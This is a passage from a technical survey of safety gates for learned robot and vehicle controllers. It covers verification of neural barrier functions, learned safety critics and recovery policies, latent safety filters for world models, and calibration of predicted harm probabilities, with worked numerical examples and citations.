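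Other properties were false or remained unresolved. "Clear of conflict" should never get the worst score of the five options when an intruder is distant and much slower, but the solver found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. It also found a counterexample in a network that should have either kept its earlier weak left advisory or switched to "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large. A limit on the score of "clear of conflict" for distant, slow intruders held on 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time checking whether a network never outputs a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

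None of the ten properties rules out a collision between two aircraft. Each concerns a single piece of advice, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in response. A barrier function can rule out collisions because its second requirement includes the dynamics, but including them also makes the function harder to verify.

### Bounding the network over whole regions

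Newer verifiers mostly avoid exact case analysis. They compute a lower bound on the quantity being checked over a region of states, and if the bound is positive, every state in the region passes.

For example, suppose the verifier must show that F(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.2 is positive for every x between −1 and 1. A simple lower bound for the ReLU is zero, which gives F(x) ≥ −x/2 + 0.2. This bound is −0.3 at x = 1, so the check is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the region at zero. On the right half, the ReLU equals x, so F(x) = x/2 + 0.2. On the left half, the ReLU equals zero, so F(x) = −x/2 + 0.2. F is at least 0.2 on both halves, which completes the proof.

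In a large network, the verifier passes such linear bounds through layer by layer and keeps splitting any region that remains inconclusive. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used tool does this for tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. SMT solvers make little use of such hardware, which is one reason they scale poorly. Before calculating any bounds, the tool searches for a counterexample by following the slope of F downhill, because finding one makes a long proof attempt unnecessary. The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown", which leaves the gate without a proof even if its barrier is valid.

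The barrier condition contains the slope of h multiplied by the dynamics, so a verifier must bound the network's slopes as well as its output. Vertovec and colleagues worked out how to do this for networks with smooth activation functions. They compared their method with the SMT solver dReal on identical networks. Their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two problems that took dReal about 11 and 30 minutes, and it finished two more on which dReal timed out.

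Their slowest proof took 36 minutes and examined three million regions, although the network was one of the smaller ones. The verifier has to split regions most finely where h or the barrier condition is close to zero, so a network that barely satisfies the condition is slow to verify even if it is small.

### Training until the proof succeeds

If a failed verification produces a counterexample, the designer can add it to the training data and try again, but this loop can take many rounds. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) merges training and verification by training on regions instead of points. The training loss is calculated from the worst value that the network could take anywhere in each region, so a loss of zero proves that every state satisfies the requirements. *Training with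 Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the same idea to systems with random disturbances.

On 13 test problems, Kranzlmüller and colleagues' method succeeded from all ten random starting points. On an eight-dimensional problem, a tool that alternates training and verification succeeded in 80% of runs and took 48 seconds on average, while theirs took one second. However, the test systems have no control input, so the barrier only has to show that a fixed system stays safe. This is easier than showing that some control can keep a system safe from every permitted state.

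Their results also suggest that the number of dimensions is a poor measure of difficulty. A nine-dimensional problem took 1.1 seconds, while a two-dimensional one with exponential terms took 19 seconds. The harder dynamics required a deeper network, and deeper networks were harder to train to zero loss. On a simple four-dimensional system, the smallest network always succeeded, while the deepest succeeded in at most half the runs.

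### Covering the gaps between samples

Samples can support a proof if the designer knows how quickly the function can change between them. A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the most it can change per unit of distance. Suppose the barrier condition holds with a margin of at least 0.1 at every sample, and the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 5. Then the margin cannot fall below zero within 0.02 of any sample. If every state lies within 0.02 of a sample, the condition holds everywhere. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) contrasts this kind of guarantee with probabilistic ones, which always allow for some violations.

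The drawback is that the number of samples needed grows rapidly with dimension. With these figures, a grid over a square of side 1 needs 1,296 points, but a grid over a six-dimensional cube of side 1 needs about 57 billion.

*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) reduces the number of samples needed by spacing them more widely deep inside the permitted region, where h can fall further before the system leaves it. In a two-dimensional example, this cut the number from 2.1–2.8 million to 112,000–274,000.

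But the proof in this example needs an upper limit on how quickly the controlled system's next state can change with its current state. Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimated this limit by comparing many pairs of sampled states and taking the largest ratio of the change in next state to the change in current state. The true limit may be larger than this estimate but not smaller. If it is larger, the samples are too far apart and the proof fails, so the proof still depends on how the system behaves in states that were not sampled.

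The table shows the scale that these methods reached.

| Method | State variables | Network representing h | Run time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation with splitting | 2 to 4 | From two layers of 64 neurons to three layers of 128, 256 and 128 | 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes | Vertovec and colleagues |
| Training on whole regions | 2 to 9, without control inputs | At most 10 neurons per layer in the designs compared | 0.5 to 19 seconds on average, including training | Kranzlmüller and colleagues |
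| Lipschitz covering | 2 | Two layers of 10 neurons | 6 to 15 seconds | Mulagaleti and Del Prete |

These run times are short enough for an engineer to verify a barrier many times a day, but the systems are small. Researchers have trained reachability networks for systems with 40 and 80 variables, but they have only measured how often those networks err. For now, engineers who want a proof for a learned barrier have to keep both the system and the network simple.

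### Verifying a function that scores actions

To apply a barrier, the gate needs a model of the dynamics at run time to predict how h will change. It doesn't need this model if a function Q(x, u) directly scores action u in state x, because it can accept the action whenever the score is at least zero. Most safety critics have this form, and most have no supporting proof.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, show what such a proof requires. With positive scores meaning safe, Q must satisfy two conditions:

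1. If Q(x, u) ≥ 0, then x is not in the failure set.
2. If Q(x, u) ≥ 0, then the state that follows has at least one action whose score is also at least zero.

The first condition ensures that no state along the way counts as harm, and the second ensures that an accepted action always leads to a state where another acceptable action is available. Together they keep the system safe for all time, provided that an acceptable action is available at the start.

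The solver represents each ReLU with a variable that is either 0 or 1 and searches for a violation. A second network is trained to suggest the next action, so the solver doesn't have to search over every possible one. If the suggested action always has an acceptable score, the second condition holds.

The method was tested on four simulated systems, including a wheeled robot and a robot arm, each with three to six state and control variables in total. Before verification, the learned functions labelled some states inside the failure set as safe. Training on counterexamples removed these errors but made the functions more cautious. An ordinary network became so cautious that it allowed no actions, which satisfies both conditions trivially but would make a gate refuse everything. A network that multiplies separate representations of the state and the action kept a usable set of actions in all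 four systems, although in the simplest system this set was still smaller than the true set.

Li and colleagues describe the gate as "model-free", which is accurate at runtime. But the second condition refers to the state that follows an action, and the solver computes that state from known equations of motion. The proof therefore covers only a robot whose motion follows those equations.

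## Estimating future failure with learned safety critics

The proof for a function that scores actions needed equations of motion, which are unavailable for many robots that handle cables, liquids or loose objects. Engineers can still train a safety critic on recorded data. Each record covers one step and lists the state, the action, the next state and whether failure occurred. From these single-step records, the critic has to learn to predict failures many steps ahead.

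### What the score means

Many critics estimate the *discounted probability of future failure*. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced a method called SQRL that trains the critic to satisfy

**Q(x, u) = 1 if x is a failure state, and otherwise γ × the expected value of Q(x′, u′)**

Here x′ is the next state, u′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a high score means danger. If γ were 1, the score would be the probability that the system ever fails after taking action u and then following the policy.

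A smaller γ gives distant failures less weight. A certain failure 100 steps ahead scores 0.99^100, or 0.37, when γ is 0.99, but only 0.006 when γ is 0.95. With γ at 0.99, a score of 0.37 can therefore mean certain failure in 100 steps or a 37% chance of failure almost immediately. If a gate uses a γ of 0.95 and blocks actions that score above 0.1, it will not react to a certain failure until the failure is 44 steps away, which is less than a second's warning for a robot that acts 50 times a second.

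Other critics estimate the *discounted safety value*, a learned version of the reachability recursion. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use one to keep a humanoid robot away from people. With positive values meaning safe, and g(x) again standing for the margin in state x, their rule is

**Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min { g(x), Q(x′, u′) }**

This time u′ is the safest action available in the next state, and a second network learns to propose it. The output is a margin, such as a distance in metres, rather than a probability. This rule requires the designer to define a margin for every state, whereas estimating a failure probability requires only a yes-or-no label.

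Discounting can change the sign of the safety value. When the cart is 9 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the true value is −1. With one-second steps, its margins under full braking are 9, 1.5 and −1. At a discount of 0.9, the value at the second step is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.75, and the value at the start is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−0.75) = +0.225. A perfectly trained critic would therefore classify this state as safe. At a discount of 0.99, the starting value is −0.88, which has the right sign.

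Discounting makes both targets underestimate danger. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it is hard to know how strict it should be. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares several critics with the true safety value for a system much like the cart. SQRL's critic mostly identified the right states as safe, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

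Designers can't set γ to 1 because the training equation would then have useless solutions, such as a critic that gives every action a failure score of 1. Values close to 1 can also cause problems. In experiments with robots navigating around obstacles, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that a higher γ carried more information about distant failures. But when γ was too high, high scores spread so far from the obstacles that the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

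A critic can also predict failure within a fixed horizon. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay upright for the next 25 steps, or half a second. Extending the horizon to 50 steps, which should have given earlier warning, made the critic harder to train and too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. The robot tended to do worse with the longer horizon, particularly under strong pushes.

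### Training, gating and recovery

Recovery RL is an early system that combines a critic with a learned backup policy, called a recovery policy. It first collects examples of failure, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle, and trains both on them before the robot starts learning its task. During task learning, the gate accepts any action that the critic scores at or below a threshold and otherwise lets the recovery policy choose. The critic, recovery policy and task policy all continue to learn from the results.

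The recovery policy was either a network trained to minimise the critic's score or a planner that simulated actions in a learned dynamics model and picked those with the lowest scores. The planner did much better than the network when a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

During training, the method's ratio of task successes to failures exceeded the next best method's by a factor of 2 to 20 on six simulated tasks and by a factor of 3 on a physical surgical robot.

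In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic predicted these failures but the recovery policy could not prevent them. The critic may instead have given its warning too late. If a gate lets the cart coast to 9 m before braking, the backup policy is in control at impact, but the collision still happens because the critic missed the danger earlier.

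More recent systems tackle harder tasks. In *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a robot arm learns to plug a USB connector into a motherboard without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. The critic uses camera images to estimate both the probability of failure and its own uncertainty, and the gate blocks an action if either is too high. People trained the recovery policy by steering the arm away from near-failures 200 times.

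Over a three-hour training session, the robot caused an average of 56 unsafe events without a gate, 35 with an SQRL-style critic and 15 with SEVI. Both gated systems used the same recovery policy, so SEVI's improvement over SQRL came from its critic and its rule for refusing actions. SEVI had 32 unsafe events when its gate ignored uncertainty, so most of that improvement came from refusing actions for which the critic's predictions were uncertain.

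Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is still a high rate for anything more fragile than a motherboard. In a separate test, SEVI's critic raised an alarm in 82% of failed runs. This fell to 57% with unfamiliar objects in view and the cables rearranged, changes that could easily happen on a workbench.

At run time, FAITH uses a network to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the safety critic's score acceptable. If no action has an acceptable score, the same network, rather than a separate recovery policy, looks for the least harmful one. After a hard push, for example, the humanoid stopped balancing and fell away from the person it was protecting.

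| Simulated task | No gate | Best hand-designed barrier | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking near a protected region | 80.4% safe | 99.95% safe | 99.95% safe |
| The same, with a push at the start | 21.5% safe | 84.5% safe | 85.5% safe |

Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 simulations of each task, so 99.95% corresponds to two failures. In the walking task, the hand-designed barrier, which used a very simple model of the robot's motion, was just as safe as the learned gate, but the robot followed its walking commands better with the learned gate. In the push task, nobody knows how many of the remaining failures were avoidable, because the true safe set of a humanoid with 29 joints is unknown. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated FAITH on a physical robot but did not report failure rates for it.

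### Why critics make mistakes

A critic needs examples of failure, which become rarer as the agent improves. Ju and colleagues point out that a critic trained mostly on recent, safe behaviour can stop recognising failures it once detected. They therefore keep past failures in a separate store and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it.

Training a safety critic on a larger share of failures than occurs in use can distort its predicted probabilities. Suppose half of the training examples are failures, but only 1% of cases in use are. A score of 50% then corresponds to a real probability of about 1%, unless the designer corrects for the difference.

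A safety critic can learn from a modest number of examples. In the block task, Recovery RL worked well with 1,000 recorded steps of pretraining data and became significantly worse only with fewer. But this kind of data is harder to collect when failures hurt people, because researchers can topple blocks repeatedly but can't deliberately drive cars into pedestrians.

*Bootstrapping* is another source of error. The training target for one state contains the critic's own estimate for the next, so errors spread back to earlier states. If the update rule also selects the action with the best score, it tends to pick actions whose safety the critic overestimates. Suppose a collision is unavoidable and all ten available actions have a true safety value of −1. If the critic's errors are independent and spread evenly between −2 and +2, each action has a one in four chance of a positive score. The chance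 that at least one gets a positive score, and so looks safe, is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. The critic is then trained to score the previous state as safe too. An agent that learns to get its actions past the gate can exploit the same errors.

These errors are likely to be largest for actions absent from the data. A robot that has always slowed gently near people has no record of what happens when it stops abruptly, so the critic has to extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues sometimes let the backup policy control the robot during training so that the data include its actions. When they left this out in a simple test with one position and one speed, the share of safe runs from states where safety was possible fell from 100% to 84% on average, and results varied widely between training runs.

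A failure probability also depends on what the agent does next. When the cart is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, coasting for a tenth of a second is safe if full braking follows but leads to a crash if the cart never brakes. A critic could correctly assign this action a failure probability of 0 or 1, depending on the policy it evaluates.

Srinivasan and colleagues' training data included random behaviour from early in training, so even a cautious action could look dangerous because reckless ones had followed it. They solved this by evaluating a policy that takes only actions the critic accepts. The resulting scores depend on how the gate intervenes, so an engineer who changes the threshold or the backup policy may also have to retrain the critic.

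The safety value avoids this dependence on the agent's policy because it is defined by the best available action at every later step. In practice, a learned backup network has to find that action. If it picks a poor one, the critic's estimate of the safety value will be too low, and the gate will refuse more actions that are safe.

### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

A common way to reduce these errors is to train several critics and use the more pessimistic scores. Recovery RL trains two and takes the higher risk estimate. Ju and colleagues train a larger *ensemble* and average only the most pessimistic estimates. Disagreement within an ensemble is also a useful warning that the training data cover a situation poorly.

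Eisele and colleagues use disagreement among learned dynamics models to identify uncertain regions, and their gate keeps the agent out of them. As the agent collects data, the models agree over a larger region and the gate becomes less restrictive. With this method, the agent failed at most once per training run in the cart-and-pole task. The region was harder to enlarge for a walking robot with 17 state variables. The method also relies on the models being accurate wherever they agree.

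Critics in an ensemble usually learn from the same data with the same labels and discount, so they tend to miss the same hazards. Independent errors are therefore a strong assumption. If five critics each missed 10% of hazards independently, all five would miss the same hazard only once in 100,000 cases. In the USB task, an ensemble detected 82% of failing runs in familiar conditions but only 43% after the objects and cables changed, which was worse than SEVI's single forward pass.

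The Conservative Safety Critics method adds a training penalty that pushes a critic's risk estimates up. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* notes that this kind of objective ensures caution in expectation but not at every state, so the critic may still underestimate risk in some states.

Designs also differ in what the gate does when the critic is uncertain. SEVI hands control to the recovery policy. In Ju and colleagues' gate, greater disagreement makes the correction to the action smaller for the same predicted shortfall in safety. This prevents an unreliable critic from making large changes, but the gate also intervenes more weakly in unfamiliar situations, where the agent may be unreliable too.

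### What a world model leaves out

A robot with a camera receives images, not a list of positions and speeds. Many recent robots process these images with a *world model*, in which an encoder compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a *latent*, and a predictor estimates how an action will change the latent. A *latent safety filter* is a gate that takes the latent and the proposed action as input. It can learn to prevent failures that are hard to describe with equations, such as spilling a drink.

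The predictor can be wrong, particularly about situations rare in its training data. Shithil and Liu warn that its predictions may then be too optimistic, so that the gate accepts unsafe actions. Even a perfect predictor is not enough if the encoder has discarded safety-relevant information. If a safe state and an unsafe state have the same latent, the gate must make the same decision in both. When an action is safe in one state but hazardous in the other, the gate will either refuse it where it is safe or accept it where it is hazardous. A better critic cannot fix this, because it receives the same input in both states.

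*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) introduces a way to measure this problem from recorded actions labelled as safe or hazardous. Two images rarely produce exactly the same latent, so the method groups similar latents and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall into a cell containing at least one hazardous action.

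Suppose there are 100 safe actions and 10 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the 100 safe actions are in cells B and C. A gate that makes one decision per cell and misses no hazard must refuse both cells, and therefore at least 40% of safe actions. Refusing only these two cells achieves exactly 40%. The same argument proves the general case, with any number of cells. If the gate accepted cell B, it would refuse only 10% of safe actions but miss two of the ten hazards.

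Mootz and colleagues tested three ways of building a latent safety filter in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Each episode had a block somewhere in the maze, and only the camera showed where it was. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during it or while braking afterwards. They gave all three filters the same kind of classifier and set each threshold by conformal calibration, so that the filter would miss about 2% of hazards.

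| Latent that the gate reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards missed | Hazards caused by the block that were missed | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's, trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| From a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

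The three gates missed almost the same share of hazards overall, but when the block caused the hazard, using the planner's original latent led to about five times as many misses as using the separate encoder's. A gate with an overall miss rate of 2% can therefore miss one kind of hazard much more often. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as with no gate, and the share of episodes ending in wall contact fell from 37% to 6%. The other two gates cut wall contacts to 1% or less, but largely by stopping the ball before it had gone far.

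To check whether the block was missing from the latents, the researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. The same action was safe in one scene of each pair and hazardous in the other. The gate that read the planner's original latent made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The gate with the separate encoder made the right decision in both scenes of 86% of pairs.

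The overlap is useful for comparing latents, but its value depends on the size of the cells. With 200 groups of latents instead of 100, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the planner's original latent and 37% for the separate encoder's. A trained classifier can also distinguish actions within a cell, which is why the first gate refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions rather than the planner's.

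A separate encoder can recover only what the camera recorded. If the block were behind a wall, no encoder could detect it from the image, and the robot would need another sensor or a memory of earlier images.

### Why a proof about the latent may not cover the robot

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show how a robot can be unsafe even if a barrier function is proved valid for the latent and the world model predicts every latent perfectly. Working with the latent is attractive because it has far fewer numbers than an image.

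One of their examples is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it is turning, but discards the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on either, so the latent model can be exact.

Two simulated runs began with the pole in the same position. The first cart started at rest in the centre of the track, and the second started 1.5 m from the centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. The latents and control actions were identical throughout, but the first cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 seconds. A monitor that compared predicted latents with observed ones would find no error in either run. Even the full history of latents and actions would not reveal which cart was about to leave the track.

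A proof about the latent can still be useful if the hidden variables have a limited effect on safety. Mootz and colleagues define the *fiber defect* as the most that true safety can fall below a reference value among reachable states with the same latent. If the barrier never exceeds true safety at the reference states, then

**true safety ≥ value of the latent barrier − fiber defect**

In a small example, the latent barrier stays at 0.5 and the defect is 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1. With weaker damping, the hidden variable can grow larger and increase the defect, so true safety can fall below zero while the barrier stays at 0.5. If the hidden variable is unstable and can reduce safety without limit, no function of the latent can certify the system. If the latent model is inaccurate, the barrier itself may fall below zero, so a further margin is needed.

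The two margins can rank encoders differently. The researchers trained 60 encoders on the cart and pole, and required half of them to keep enough information to recover the cart's position. These 30 had a larger average prediction error than the others, 1.29 compared with 0.96, but their median estimated defect was 0.03 instead of 0.80. With the estimated margins, the barrier could certify some states as safe for 29 of these 30 encoders, but for none of the 29 others tested. An engineer who chose an encoder by prediction error alone could easily have picked one that supports no useful certificate.

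These estimates came from samples, so they do not prove that any of the encoders is safe. They also required the cart's true position, which the simulator provided. A robot that learns only from images does not have its true position, so its designers would need another way to find out which safety-relevant information the encoder has discarded.

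## When a predicted probability of harm can set the threshold

A safety critic's score affects the agent only through a threshold. Shithil and Liu set SEVI's thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, which gave a predicted-risk limit of 0.65 in the USB task. If the score is a true probability of harm, a designer can instead calculate the threshold from how bad harm and refusal would each be.

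### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a household robot loses one minute whenever its gate refuses an action, and a broken pitcher costs 50 minutes of cleaning up. The backup policy is harmless. If an action has probability p of breaking the pitcher, accepting it costs 50p minutes on average and refusing it costs one minute. The gate should therefore refuse when p is above 1/50, or 2%. In general:

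**refuse when probability of harm > cost of refusal / cost of harm**

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a refusal is penalized only if the action would have been safe. The threshold is then 1/51, and the two versions' thresholds get closer as the penalty for harm increases.

A backup policy that can cause the same harm raises the threshold by its failure rate. If the harm is 10,000 times as bad as a refusal, the threshold is 0.0001 with a harmless backup policy but 0.0051 with one that causes the harm once in 200 uses.

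A predicted probability can set the threshold only if it is the probability of harm when the gate accepts this action and keeps checking afterwards. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that looks for an alternative when the predicted collision risk of its planned path exceeds 0.3. In the formula that weighs harm against refusal, a threshold of 0.3 would mean that a collision is only about three times as bad as a refusal. But the formula doesn't apply here, because the predicted risk assumes that the car keeps to the path for four seconds. The gate checks again every 0.2 seconds, so the car can often still brake in time.

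The gate also makes bad decisions when the predicted probability is wrong. If the critic outputs 1% for actions that break the pitcher 6% of the time, the gate accepts them and loses an average of three minutes on each, when refusing would have lost only one.

### Measuring calibration

Let Y be 1 if harm follows an action and 0 if it doesn't, and let f be the forecast, meaning the predicted probability of harm. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if

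**E[Y | f = p] = p for every value p that the predictor outputs**

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that, for any loss function, a user who acts on such forecasts will have the average loss the forecasts implied, and no other rule based only on the forecasts would have lowered it.

To check calibration, engineers usually sort forecasts into groups, called bins, and compare the mean forecast in each bin with the observed frequency of harm. A *reliability diagram* plots one against the other, so perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Here is an example with 1,000 forecasts:

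| Forecasts in bin | Mean forecast | Harms | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1% | 27 | 3% |
| 100 | 30% | 20 | 20% |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. Here it is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028. With the robot's 2% threshold, the ten-point gap in the second bin doesn't affect the decision, because the gate refuses at both 20% and 30%. The two-point gap in the first bin makes the gate accept 900 actions that it should refuse, so a predictor with a small ECE can still lead to wrong decisions on most actions.

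ECE also depends on how the engineer chooses the bins. For this reason *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, relies mainly on two *proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule is proper if the predictor gets the best expected score by outputting the true probability. The Brier score is the average of (f − Y)². If the true probability is q, its expected value is

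**(f − q)² + q(1 − q)**

which is lowest when f = q. The other rule, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Both rules reward a predictor for separating dangerous actions from safe ones as well as for calibration.

Engineers can often correct miscalibrated forecasts with held-out data. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every forecast by one fitted number, the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns a 5% forecast into about 19%. *Platt scaling* fits a logistic curve, and *isotonic regression* fits any step function that never decreases. Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression brings one measure of calibration error towards zero as data accumulate, while Platt scaling can leave forecasts miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

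Recalibration can also correct the inflated probabilities of a model trained on extra failures. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) does this for forecasts of extreme events.

### Errors that the average hides

If 1% of proposed actions are hazardous, a predictor that outputs 1% for every action is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for a gate, because any threshold would either accept every action or refuse them all.

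A predictor can also be calibrated on average because its errors cancel. Suppose the robot's critic outputs 1.5% for carrying the pitcher across any floor, but the true probability is 0.5% on dry floors and 2.5% on wet ones. If both kinds of floor are equally common, the forecast is correct on average. But a gate with a threshold between 1.5% and 2.5% will accept actions on wet floors that it should refuse.

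*Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, such as wet floors, dry floors and rooms with children. The usual measure is the largest calibration error across the groups, with each group's error weighted by its share of all cases. A group that makes up 0.1% of cases therefore has a weighted error of at most 0.001, however wrong its forecasts are, even though it may be the group that matters most for a gate.

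Multicalibration can also need more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that training a predictor to a multicalibration error of ε takes about 1/ε³ cases, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 takes a million cases instead of 10,000. The higher requirement applies when the number of groups can grow as the target error shrinks. With a small fixed set of groups, about 1/ε² cases are enough.

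The designer has to choose the groups, and may not think of wet floors. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a result that suggests a way to look for missing groups. Gollakota and colleagues showed that checking for multicalibration is equivalent to predicting a model's losses better than its own forecasts do. Engineers can therefore train another model to predict the critic's losses. If it predicts them better than the critic's own forecasts do, it has found a pattern of cases in which the critic is miscalibrated.

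### Calibration for one decision

A gate with one fixed threshold only needs each forecast to be on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency of harm. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) considers a related property, *decision calibration*, which requires forecasts to correctly predict the average loss from the decisions based on them. For yes-or-no outcomes, requiring this at every possible threshold is equivalent to ordinary calibration. Decision calibration therefore has the same weakness as ordinary calibration. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) notes that always outputting the average outcome satisfies it.

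Checking whether forecasts support good decisions is hard because even perfectly calibrated forecasts can look badly wrong, however large the sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which perfectly calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each exact value occurs only once in any sample, so the observed frequency at that value is either 0 or 1. The paper proves that no measure of calibration error can both protect every user who acts on exact forecasts and approach zero on samples of perfectly calibrated ones. Its solution is for users to round the forecasts before acting on them, so that many cases share each value.

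Rossellini and colleagues keep the exact forecasts but compare the gate only with rules that never switch from refusing to accepting as the forecast rises. For each interval of forecasts, they multiply the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency by the share of forecasts in the interval. The largest product is the *cutoff calibration error*, which is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 in the table above. No rule of this kind can beat the cost-based threshold by more than twice this error, in units where one refusal and one harm together cost 1.

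This guarantee is useful when harm and refusal are about equally bad. If harm is 10,000 times as bad, a cutoff error of 0.001 still allows an avoidable loss equivalent to up to 20 refusals per action, while refusing everything would lose only one. For the guarantee to beat refusing everything, the error would have to be below 0.00005, and measuring it that precisely would take about 200 billion labelled forecasts under the paper's general bound. Counting harms directly is more efficient, because the bound doesn't take advantage of harm being rare.

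### Forecasts of one in 10,000

Suppose a harm is 10,000 times as bad as a refusal, so the threshold is 0.0001. An engineer collects 100,000 forecasts close to this level and records what happened after each action. If the forecasts are right, about 10 of the actions will lead to harm. An observed count of 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18 harms, so the data determine the true rate only to within a factor of about two, from 0.00005 to 0.00018.

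An error of this size is tolerable in itself. If the true rate is 0.0002, the average loss per accepted action is 2 instead of 1. But the engineer has to repeat the count for every group that might differ. If only 1% of forecasts fall near the threshold, collecting 100,000 of them takes 10 million actions. Outside a simulator, collecting them also means letting about 10 harms happen.

More precise estimates require many more forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a relative standard error of about 14% for events that occurred 50 times. Observing that many events here would take 500,000 forecasts. That study ran its models about four billion times to obtain reference probabilities, and some of the rarest were still based on about four occurrences.

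A gate can also accept actions on the strength of a record without any harm. If n independent cases from the same distribution produce no harm, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For this limit to reach the threshold,

**harm-free cases needed ≈ 3 × cost of harm / cost of refusal**

The household robot needs 150 such cases for each kind of action, and the gate with the 0.0001 threshold needs 30,000. Testing whole vehicles or aircraft is slow for the same reason.

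Overall scores barely change when a critic misjudges very small probabilities. If a critic outputs 0.00009 for actions that cause harm with probability 0.001, a gate with a threshold of 0.0001 accepts them, even though their expected loss is ten times the loss from refusing. The error adds less than one millionth to the expected Brier score. It adds about 0.0015 to the expected log loss, which is easier to detect but still small.

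When there are too few harms to count, engineers can extrapolate from more common events. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) shows that a fitted curve can estimate much smaller probabilities than counting can, if the curve has the right shape in the tail. Temperature scaling relies on the same kind of assumption. A temperature of 1.2 raises a forecast of 30% to 33%, which could easily go unnoticed, but it raises a forecast of 0.01% to 0.046%. Whether the gate accepts an action then depends mostly on an assumption that nobody has checked at such low probabilities.

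### How well calibrated harm predictors are

Most published measurements are about much more common events. Li and colleagues tested their collision predictor on about 6,000 moments of simulated driving in two towns that were not in its training data. At each moment, they compared the predicted risk of 15 constant-speed trajectories with whether each would have hit another road user. The calibration error was about 0.07. The predictor overestimated risk in the middle of the range. Trajectories with a predicted risk of 35% would have hit someone 24% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 75% would have done so 57% of the time.

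The predictor was far too optimistic when it predicted low risk. Among trajectories with a predicted risk of exactly zero, 7.1% hit someone when the predictor used only the car's own sensors. Adding detections from roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%. One reason is that the calculation multiplies the chances of avoiding each detected road user, so an undetected person adds nothing to the predicted risk. Recalibration could raise every prediction of zero to 7.1%, but a gate with a 2% threshold would then block all of those trajectories, including the 93% that hit no one.

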